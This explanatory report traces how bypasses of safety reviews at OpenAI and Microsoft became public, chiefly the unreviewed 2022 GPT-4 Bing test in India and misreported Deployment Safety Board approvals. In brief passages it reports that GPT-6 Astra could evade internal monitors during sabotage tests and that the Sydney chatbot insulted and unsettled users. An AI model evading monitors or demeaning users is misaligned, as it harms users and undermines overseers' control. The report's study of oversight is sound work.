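# How bypasses of AI lab safety oversight became publicly known

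## Safety oversight bodies, bypasses and channels of disclosure

Companies that build advanced AI models largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and several have set up internal bodies to check that decision. An oversight body is a board, committee or team with a stated role in reviewing or supervising a developer's safety decisions. A bypass is a decision a company makes without a required review, based on a false account of that review, or contrary to its result. The public has learned of bypasses from former directors, staff who quit, leaks, lawsuits, official letters, compilations by watchdog groups and, occasionally, the companies themselves. Most of the documented cases concern one company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

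### What an outsider sees of a release

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's published set of safety rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release. "Critical" means, roughly, that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

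OpenAI published a lot about the safety of GPT-6 Astra, some of it unflattering. A system card is the report on a model's tests and risks that a developer publishes with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers how often the model refused harmful requests under attack, how it treats users under 18, and what controls applied to its use inside the company. It also includes a log of later corrections. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement from release day, OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

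Two days before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI does not say in either statement which person or committee judged the safeguards sufficient, or whether anyone disagreed. Nothing in the statements points to a bypass, but OpenAI could have written the same words if the chief executive had overridden a reviewer.

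No government required developers to get its approval before releasing a model. The Next Web (2026) explained at the time that US developers could give agencies early access to a model for up to 30 days, but only voluntarily. The European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models in August, but developers do not have to wait for its approval to release them. So the labs' internal bodies were the only ones whose approval a release could require.

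### The bodies involved

The most senior of these bodies in November 2023 was the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which OpenAI (2023) called the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The nonprofit controlled the company that investors had funded. MacLellan (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that these investors had no say on the board. The independent directors held no equity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described the board's power under the company's charter to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can. On paper, this is about as strong as corporate oversight gets, but part-time directors still depend on the chief executive for much of what they know.

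The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, works much closer to the models. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by late 2023 and builds products on its models. Microsoft (2023) described the DSB's procedure in a paper of 26 October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one triggers a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", for instance in a product. Teams from the companies then prepare detailed records of how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. The DSB reviews those records, and part of its job is to find out what the model can do. Afterwards, Microsoft separately reviews the model as built into a product.

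That is a decent outline of a process, but it has some large gaps. In the passage on the DSB, Microsoft doesn't name any members, give a voting rule, or explain what happens if one company wants to ship a model and the other does not. The DSB's age is also a little unclear. In the paper, Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them. In June 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald also ran, that a *predecessor* to the safety board had approved the GPT-4 technology Microsoft released in early 2023. Both statements can be true if the body changed its name or form.

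OpenAI has since added two more bodies. One, the Safety Advisory Group, dates from December 2023 and reviews test results and recommends what to do. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms and can override the group. Tong reported for Reuters that the board can reverse the executives' decision.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group, and OpenAI (2024) listed the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its leaders. Altman left that September, when the committee became an independent committee of the board. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and the foundation has added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a member.

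OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release" in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter used a weaker phrase, saying the committee can "request delays". The difference matters because a launch over the committee's objection breaks a rule only if the committee can order a delay.

### Five kinds of bypass

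A bypass therefore need not break any rule. When OpenAI's chief executive overrides the Safety Advisory Group, the framework permits it, and it is still a decision against the result of a review. The known and alleged cases fall into five kinds:

- Review skipped: the company tests or releases a model before the required review. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, raised such a case in a letter to Altman: a 2022 test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, without the DSB's approval.
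- Approval misreported: someone gives a false account of what the reviewers decided, or of whether they had to decide at all. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one.
- Review shortened: the reviewers get less time than the work needs. OpenAI reportedly squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week, The Decoder wrote.
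- Objection overruled: the reviewers object and the company goes ahead. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, and Microsoft launched anyway, according to a Verge article copied on techyes.
- Body dissolved or reorganised: the company closes the body or changes who sits on it. OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" team in May 2024.

Some of these examples may not be bypasses. One week of testing is a bypass only if the company's own rules required more. The Bing warning came from OpenAI's team, and the report does not show that the team had a formal say over Microsoft's launch.

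Dissolving a team is the most awkward case, because companies often reorganise for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's Superalignment team researched how to manage the risks of powerful models. The company folded the team's remaining members into other research groups less than ten days before it announced the Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). Something similar happened in October 2024, after the departure of Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI. Part of the work went to OpenAI's chief economist, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going (Fortune, 2024).

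Nothing in these reports suggests that a release needed either team's approval, so closing the teams was not a bypass in the sense defined above. It would have been one if OpenAI had closed a team to avoid a pending review, or had then let reviews required by its own framework lapse. OpenAI may still have lost a good deal of safety expertise, which could easily matter more than one skipped review.

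### Grades of evidence

Evidence for a bypass comes in five grades. The weakest is a second-hand account, which is what a witness was told. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in the June 2024 article that he was told Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval for the India test. Next is a first-hand account, which is what a witness saw or did, followed by documents from the time, such as emails, minutes and contracts. The fourth grade is sworn testimony, a statement made under oath in court or in a deposition (the transcribed questioning of a witness before trial). The fifth is a company's own admission that the bypass happened.

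Each grade is usually stronger than the one before, but there are many exceptions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". His account is first-hand, but it is weak evidence of any specific bypass because it doesn't identify a review that anyone skipped.

Sworn testimony can be second-hand too. In May 2026 a court in Oakland, California, saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to another Verge article copied on techyes, she testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. So her evidence on what Altman said is first-hand, but her evidence on what the lawyers had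 decided rests on what Kwon told her.

Denials should also be treated as weak evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed, because Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later reversed its denial that the test had taken place, as Warren and Trahan recounted in their letter. Kokotajlo's claim had little evidence behind it when it appeared, but the part about the test was right.

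### November 2023

Many of the disclosures trace back to five days in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. In a statement OpenAI published the same day, the board said it had done so because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as its chair, and he quit within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Murati became interim chief executive.

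The board gave no example of what Altman had withheld, and others soon gave differing explanations for his removal. On Saturday Sutskever suggested to staff that it had been necessary to keep OpenAI to its mission. Later that day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who also said that Altman had not been removed over any specific disagreement on safety.

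By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Microsoft had offered the two men a new research division. Sutskever apologised and called for their reinstatement. Fortune (2023) reported that early on Wednesday the 22nd, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair and Larry Summers as a member. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor also announced a non-voting seat for Microsoft and a review of the events. The new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review.

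Altman's return is probably better described as the board reversing its own decision, because it was about to lose the company's staff, than as a bypass of the board. The directors negotiated the settlement themselves, and Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for it. It could still be called a bypass, since within a week of the dismissal Altman was back and three of the four remaining directors were on their way out. The details behind the word "candid" came out only later, through interviews with the former directors and through a lawsuit.

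### The channels

A disclosure channel is the route by which information about a bypass reaches the public. Former directors know what executives told the board, and two of OpenAI's independent directors were no longer on it after November 2023. Departing staff know what happened in their own teams, but many first had to decide whether to sign an exit agreement with the company. OpenAI's included a non-disparagement clause, which barred signers from criticising the company even with true statements. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. Other insiders leak documents or talk to reporters anonymously.

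Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed the lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. Skipped safety reviews were not the main complaint. But US lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other and from third parties, and the questioning extended to the DSB. A court can also unseal filings, which means releasing ones it had kept confidential.

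Legislators can write to a company for answers, as Warren and Trahan did, and anyone can complain to a regulator. Watchdog groups gather scattered reports in one place. *The OpenAI Files*, a compilation from June 2025, is the best-known example, though Fortune (2025) noted that much of it had already appeared in the press. Companies also publish their own reports and sometimes invite outsiders to review them.

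These channels can be compared by what each one shows, how late it comes, how good the evidence is, and what it leaves out. Lateness is measured by the disclosure lag, the time between a bypass and the first public report that identifies it as one. Under this definition, the board's statement of 17 November 2023 did not disclose a bypass, because readers could not have identified from it a review that went wrong.

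OpenAI appears most often in the record partly because so many of these channels opened there. Its board publicly fired the chief executive, a wealthy co-founder sued it, and its exit agreements caused a scandal. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed the open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise in June 2024, but the specific complaint that came with it was about OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer with a loyal board, contented former employees and no co-founder suing it could have skipped just as many reviews without outsiders learning of any.

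## The unreviewed GPT-4 test in India, traced through each disclosure

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the DSB's approval. Details came out over three and a half years through a support forum, the press, a former employee, a book and a court case. To recognise the test as a bypass, an outsider had to know that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India, that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and that the DSB had not approved the test. The first fact was public almost immediately, but the other two took much longer to emerge.

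### A complaint on a support forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Fortune). *Items tagged bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread: "I am perfect and superior."

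A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the customer service representative on the forum did not know what either user meant and asked whether this was about Bing.

Anyone could read about the test on Microsoft's website while it was running. Gupta's account was first-hand and included the chatbot's replies. Fortune could not authenticate them, though they closely resembled what other users saw three months later. But Gupta could not have known which model was behind Sydney or whether a safety board had reviewed it.

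It isn't certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had been running a chatbot called Sydney in India on older models since late 2020. The timing fits GPT-4, since OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo also later said that the DSB learned of the India test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, which fits Gupta's post. It would be surprising if the post and the test were unrelated, but this evidence doesn't prove a connection.

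### "Earlier models"

Hardly anyone noticed the thread until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to a limited set of users and it insulted and unsettled some of them. The New York Times put one conversation on its front page, in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. On 20 February, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, pointed to Gupta's post and wrote on the social network Mastodon that Microsoft seemed to have tried Sydney in India and Indonesia before bringing it to the United States. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote the next day that he had at first thought the thread was a hoax.

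Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokesperson, told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for "a chat feature based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. Semafor received nearly the same statement, and Futurism reported that a spokesperson seemed to confirm the earlier testing.

The company's own statement settled the first of the three facts but was misleading, or at best incomplete, on the second. Readers would naturally take "earlier models" to mean models older than the one in the new Bing. That was presumably true of the chatbot in 2020, but Roulston did not say which model Microsoft was running in India in late 2022, when Gupta complained.

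In March, Microsoft acknowledged that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as GeekWire reported on the day OpenAI unveiled the model. A reader could then have wondered whether the chatbot that had behaved the same way in November was also GPT-4, but would have had no reason to suspect that an approval was missing.

Journalists at the time mostly covered this as a story about a bad product. Semafor's reporter was bewildered that Microsoft had not caught the chatbot's more obvious flaws before launch, and criticised the company for not initially disclosing the India test or what it had learned. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that nobody had complained in the year that Sydney had been running in several markets. He later conceded that his team had missed some complaints.

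### Microsoft's paper for the UK summit

Microsoft's October 2023 paper on the DSB's procedure made the test harder to see, because it listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed and did not mention India in its account of Bing Chat's release. The paper presented Bing Chat as an example of careful deployment. Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the model for weaknesses by attacking it, and a second team had done the same with the finished application before a "limited release preview". Microsoft then released it gradually, with content filters and a cap on the number of exchanges per session.

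Everything in it could be true. The DSB could have reviewed GPT-4 properly after Microsoft had already given an early version to users in India. Microsoft gave no date for the review, and most readers would have concluded that it came before any public use.

Ordinary people were using the model inside a commercial search engine, so it seems a stretch to argue that this small live trial was neither a release nor a deployment and needed no review yet. If Microsoft held that view, the paper was a good place to explain it.

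By then, at least one OpenAI director had known about the test for ten months. Three weeks after the paper's date, the board fired Sam Altman and did not publicly mention the test in India.

### Kokotajlo's account

On 4 June 2024, The New York Times published the first public report to identify a bypass, in the article that the NZ Herald also carried. Kokotajlo said in it that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing under test in India contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. He also said that once the DSB found out, through the reports of odd behaviour, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the model out more widely.

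The last claim, that the review board found out and let the rollout continue, has received the least attention. It may also be the most damaging, because it suggests not only that a partner company broke a rule but that the board provided little oversight. Kokotajlo, who had seen OpenAI's safety procedures from the inside, offered the episode as an example of how rarely they slowed anything down.

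Frank Shaw, speaking for Microsoft, denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 "or any OpenAI models". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record on safety and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Held did not mention India in the quoted remarks.

Shaw's denial went much further than Roulston's statement of the year before. Roulston's phrase "earlier models" could just barely have covered GPT-4 in late 2022, but Shaw ruled that out. Readers had to choose between believing a man who was repeating what colleagues had told him and an official spokesperson for the company that ran the test. It was reasonable at the time to give Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

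### When Microsoft confirmed the test

Microsoft later conceded that it had tested GPT-4 in India, though sources disagree about when it made that admission. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the test after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman in April 2026.

This can't be right, at least for the first confirmation, because Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan had already described Microsoft's reversal in their August 2024 letter to Altman. Microsoft must therefore have changed its account within roughly two months of its 4 June denial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, quotes no statement from Microsoft. It may have conflated an old confirmation with a new article, or Microsoft may have repeated the admission in 2026.

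The Madhyamam article also says Microsoft confirmed which model it had tested, but leaves unclear whether Microsoft conceded that the test lacked approval. It adds that OpenAI advised against the India test beforehand. This may be a confusion with OpenAI's warning about the general launch of the Bing chatbot, which Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarised from The Wall Street Journal in June 2023. Without better evidence, the safest assumption is that nobody at OpenAI warned Microsoft against the India test specifically.

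The correction also spread less widely than the denial. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article carries Shaw's denial in full, without a note that Microsoft later abandoned it.

### How OpenAI's board found out

Until March 2025 the story was mainly about Microsoft, and OpenAI looked partly like the wronged party because its partner had ignored a joint procedure. That month The Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, which drew on insider accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the excerpt added that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had failed to tell the board that supervised him about the test.

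Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the directors found out at the December 2022 board meeting where Altman gave his account of the GPT-4 approvals. As Tasha McCauley was leaving, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. *OpenAI #16* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the investigation, quotes the passage and treats it as confirming an anecdote already in circulation.

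OpenAI's board learned of the test by luck, because an employee decided to tell a director about it on the way out of a room. This was within weeks of Gupta's post on Microsoft's support forum. Until then, the forum's readers could have known more about the test than McCauley did.

How much this reveals about Altman depends on what he knew by December. Farrow and Marantz wrote that he had "neglected to mention" the test, which implies that he knew about it. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI's leadership was not informed at the time. If so, Altman could hardly have told the directors. The passage doesn't give a date when he heard about the test in India. But news of it had clearly spread inside the company, since the employee had a name for the incident.

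The investigation also quoted Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, who worked at OpenAI at the time. He said of the episode, "It just was kind of completely ignored". Hilton's statement strengthens Kokotajlo's account, although the two are not fully independent, since both signed the open letter of June 2024. Farrow and Marantz called the model "an early version of ChatGPT", while Hagey and Kokotajlo said it was GPT-4. They probably meant the same model, since Microsoft eventually confirmed that it was GPT-4.

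### Evidence under oath

In January 2026 the court in Musk v. OpenAI unsealed thousands of pages of filings, including parts of a deposition McCauley gave in 2025, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), a copy of a Verge article. McCauley is the obvious witness on what the board knew, because she is the director the employee approached, but she can only repeat what others told her about the test itself. The January release made sworn evidence about the India test public only if the unsealed parts of her transcript cover it.

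On 7 May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her team, told the court in Oakland that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it. TechCrunch covered the hearing in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. It is unclear from the article whether Campbell had seen evidence of the missing review herself or had heard about it from colleagues, so her testimony could be second-hand.

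Still, she said it under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge it. According to TechCrunch, they got her to acknowledge that building AGI probably needs a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. TechCrunch mentions no challenge to what she said about India. OpenAI had little reason to dispute it, as Microsoft had run the test and had admitted using the model almost two years before.

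### The disclosure lags

The table counts months from Gupta's post, the earliest public trace of the test with a firm date.

| What became public | When | Months after the post |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft confirms that it tested a chatbot in India | February 2023 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo says the model was GPT-4 and the DSB had not approved the test | June 2024 | 18 |
| Microsoft confirms that it tested GPT-4 | June to August 2024 | 18 to 21 |
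| Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the board | March 2025 | 28 |
| The court unseals parts of McCauley's deposition | January 2026 | 38 |
| Campbell testifies that the test came before the DSB's review | May 2026 | 41 |

The disclosure lag is strictly about 18 months, since Kokotajlo's account was the first public report that a review had not happened. Sworn evidence took about 38 months if McCauley's unsealed testimony covers India, and about 41 if it doesn't. These figures are probably too low, because Gupta may not have been among the first users and Microsoft had access to the new model from the summer of 2022. If the test began then, the lag to Kokotajlo's account is nearly two years.

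Most of the delay was in disclosing that the test lacked approval. Microsoft could not hide the test because it needed members of the public to take part, and they were free to complain about it online. But the chatbot would have looked the same to users in India whether or not the DSB had cleared it, and the DSB did not publish a list of its decisions that could be checked against the forum posts. Only people close to the process knew, and none of them said so publicly for 18 months, until Kokotajlo did after quitting and refusing to sign the exit agreement.

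### How much the test mattered

There is a decent case that all this was minor. Campbell herself testified that the model did not present a huge risk, and the worst documented effects of the India test are rude and unnerving messages. Small live trials can also be good for safety. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after Roose's conversation with Sydney that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If so, it is better to discover it with a small group of users than with everyone at once.

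Campbell replied that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that people could rely on, and a company can't have those if it follows them only when a model is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, likewise said that "what matters is the process issue".

The precedent argument rests on the fact that part of the DSB's job was to find out what a model can do. In 2022 nobody could have excused the missing review by saying GPT-4 was fairly harmless, because the review was supposed to establish whether it was. Testing a model like GPT-6 Astra on the public before reviewing it would be far riskier.

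The defence based on live trials also has a weakness, because a trial catches problems only if someone reads the complaints. Gupta described Sydney's hostility more than two months before the February launch, but Microsoft's representative didn't understand the post, and Parakhin believed there had been no such feedback.

Mowshowitz argues instead that the test had permanent effects, because it put the idea of Sydney into the text on which developers train later models. This is less convincing as a point about India, because far more people wrote about Sydney after the launch in February 2023, when the chatbot was on the front page of The New York Times, than after a few posts on a support forum. The test would be to blame only if a proper review in 2022 would have led Microsoft to fix the chatbot before that launch.

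If Kokotajlo is right, the DSB heard about the strange behaviour before the wider rollout and let the rollout go ahead anyway. In that case, the review Microsoft skipped would probably have changed very little, and the weakness of the DSB was a bigger problem than the missing approval.

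## Former directors' interviews

Helen Toner first explained Sam Altman's firing at length six months later, in an interview published by the podcast The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024. Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from OpenAI's board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and, in some cases, lied outright. Most of the episode is about AI policy, and the part about OpenAI lasts less than ten minutes, but Toner gave examples, which the board had not done in November 2023.

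### Toner's examples

ChatGPT got most of the attention. Toner said nobody told the directors that OpenAI was about to release it, and "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". This sounds worse now than it probably was. Two days later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The launch wasn't a bypass, because no known rule required Altman to tell the board about it.

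The omission is better evidence of how little the board generally knew. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner later testified that the omission had not surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things".

Toner also said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* explains that the fund was worth $175 million and that, because Altman owned it personally, OpenAI's investors would not have received any of its profits. Altman claimed he did not benefit from it. According to *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Keach Hagey's reporting, he also said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

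That could be true, but the directors could not ask about an arrangement they had never heard of. Tech Brew reported that at the trial in 2026, Altman admitted to an indirect stake in OpenAI itself through an investment by the startup incubator Y Combinator. None of this involves a safety review, but it matters because the board's job was to put the mission before profit, and Altman had a vote on the board.

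In another example, Toner said Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper for policymakers in October 2023. The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, than to OpenAI. According to details that Hagey later reported and *OpenAI #12* lists, Altman told Ilya Sutskever that Tasha McCauley thought Toner should leave, but McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thinks this alone requires firing a chief executive. No one was better placed to confirm the lie than the directors, because Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said.

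Toner described the example closest to a bypass in one sentence. She said that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, which made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked. She did not name a process, a date or a model, and had said a moment earlier, "I can't share all the examples."

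### One approval out of three

Hagey supplied at least one of the missing details ten months later. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman presented three "somewhat controversial" GPT-4 enhancements to the board as approved in winter 2022, and Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

This accusation is much better than the one on the podcast because it is specific. The podcast accusation was that Altman gave inaccurate information about unnamed processes. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested that, and OpenAI would have struggled to rebut such a vague charge even if it was false. Here the question is whether there was one approval or three, which the DSB's records should show.

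The public learned which review had been misreported about 27 months after the December 2022 board meeting. The board's statement about candour came 11 months after the meeting and did not mention safety. Toner's interview came at 17 months and connected the false information to safety processes, but it did not identify the review.

The evidence is decent, though not conclusive. The directors heard Altman's claim themselves, but they depended on the DSB's records or on people who had taken part to know what it had decided. McCauley testified under oath that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported, but its account of her deposition does not mention the three enhancements. Toner's sworn testimony also described a pattern of behaviour rather than any one action. So the count of one in three still rests mainly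 on what insiders told reporters.

Altman could also have innocently mistaken an informal go-ahead for an approval, and Toner conceded that he always had an innocuous-sounding account of any single incident. The directors argued that there had been too many incidents for these accounts to be believable. That argument is reasonable but very hard to make in public when most of the incidents are confidential.

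How serious the false report was also depends on whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements without the DSB's approval. If it did, it skipped a review as well as misreporting one. If it waited for approval, the false report may have done little harm beyond damaging the board's trust.

### What a director can see

Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company". OpenAI's directors did not sit in on the DSB's reviews but heard about them from Altman, so they had first-hand knowledge only of what he told them.

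That makes former directors good witnesses to misreported approvals, if they had other information to check the chief executive's account against. They often got it from staff, as McCauley did with the India test. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, and sent screenshots and documentation of him "lying and being manipulative".

According to *OpenAI #12*, Sutskever collected dozens of examples, largely backed by screenshots from Mira Murati's Slack account. One was Altman's claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, from the DSB's review. Murati later testified that the claim was false. A director who relied on Altman alone would not have known there was anything to ask about.

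A shortened review would be even harder for the directors to detect. If the DSB had rushed its work and then approved a model, Altman could have truthfully told them that the model had passed. They would have had no false statement to catch, and nothing to reveal in a later interview.

### Why directors say so little

The first obstacle was the WilmerHale inquiry, which ran from December 2023 to March 2024. According to Bilawal Sidhu, host of The TED AI Show, Toner was advised to keep quiet while it lasted. Toner wrote in a post that the interview was her first long one after the inquiry closed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

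After the inquiry ended, Helen Toner still could not say everything. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, she said that former directors have continuing confidentiality obligations that former employees do not. She might also have to testify, and lawyers could use small discrepancies between her statements against her. Other people had also told her things in confidence.

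On the podcast, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. In her deposition, she said she first became aware of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. In Robertson and Lopatto's notes, she found out from screenshots on Twitter. These accounts could easily all be true, but a hostile lawyer could use the differences between them, so it was sensible to worry about discrepancies.

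Confidentiality also kept Toner from denying false claims. Soon after the firing, Reuters reported that a letter from employees about a research breakthrough called Q* had contributed to the board's decision. More than a year later, Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that this was "totally false". She had not corrected it earlier because she did not want to get ahead of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which it had since released as o1 and o3.

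During the crisis, the directors kept quiet mostly to protect a source. They felt they could not reveal how much of their information came from Murati, according to *OpenAI #12*, and they didn't tell her why they had fired Altman even as they asked her to replace him. Partly because of this silence, Murati turned against them and joined other executives in giving the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, or else the executive team would quit.

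Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that there was no "big deep dark secret" left to reveal, only a lot more "almost like boring detail". That is a good reason not to assume something terrible lies behind the examples she couldn't share. However, outsiders learned more about a safety review from the number of enhancements the DSB approved, which is also a fairly boring detail, than from anything in the podcast.

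### The WilmerHale review and what it found

OpenAI's answer to Toner was a review completed before she gave her interview. A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to conduct it. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

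WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It found that their decision was not caused by concerns about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

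The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript of the interview, and Taylor replied. He said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", repeated the finding about product safety, and added that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. OpenAI referred Engadget to the same statement.

Taylor disputed none of Toner's examples. The employees' letter showed how much support Altman had, but most of the people who signed it had not heard what he told the board. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in November 2023 that safety practices had played no part in the board's decision, but he was not a director and knew its reasons at best second-hand.

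The WilmerHale finding is much better evidence, and it contradicts Toner less than Taylor implied. Toner said that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. She did not say that they fired him because a product was dangerous. WilmerHale's list covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board. The firm also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, had accurately given the board's reasons. Toner agreed with the finding on the pace of development. "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work," she had written after stepping down, as Fortune (2023) reported.

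Some tension remains, because *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the India test, which breached a safety procedure, as one of the red flags that led to the firing. One could say that the directors worried about Altman's honesty regarding the procedure and not about the product. That distinction is real but small, since a director who learns that two enhancements lack approval will presumably start to wonder about the enhancements too.

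Other findings are more damaging to the former directors. They acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. Toner says in their defence that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected anything. She may be right, but even a short inquiry could have given the directors a written record of what the DSB had and had not approved. They badly needed that kind of evidence a few days later, when the staff demanded an explanation.

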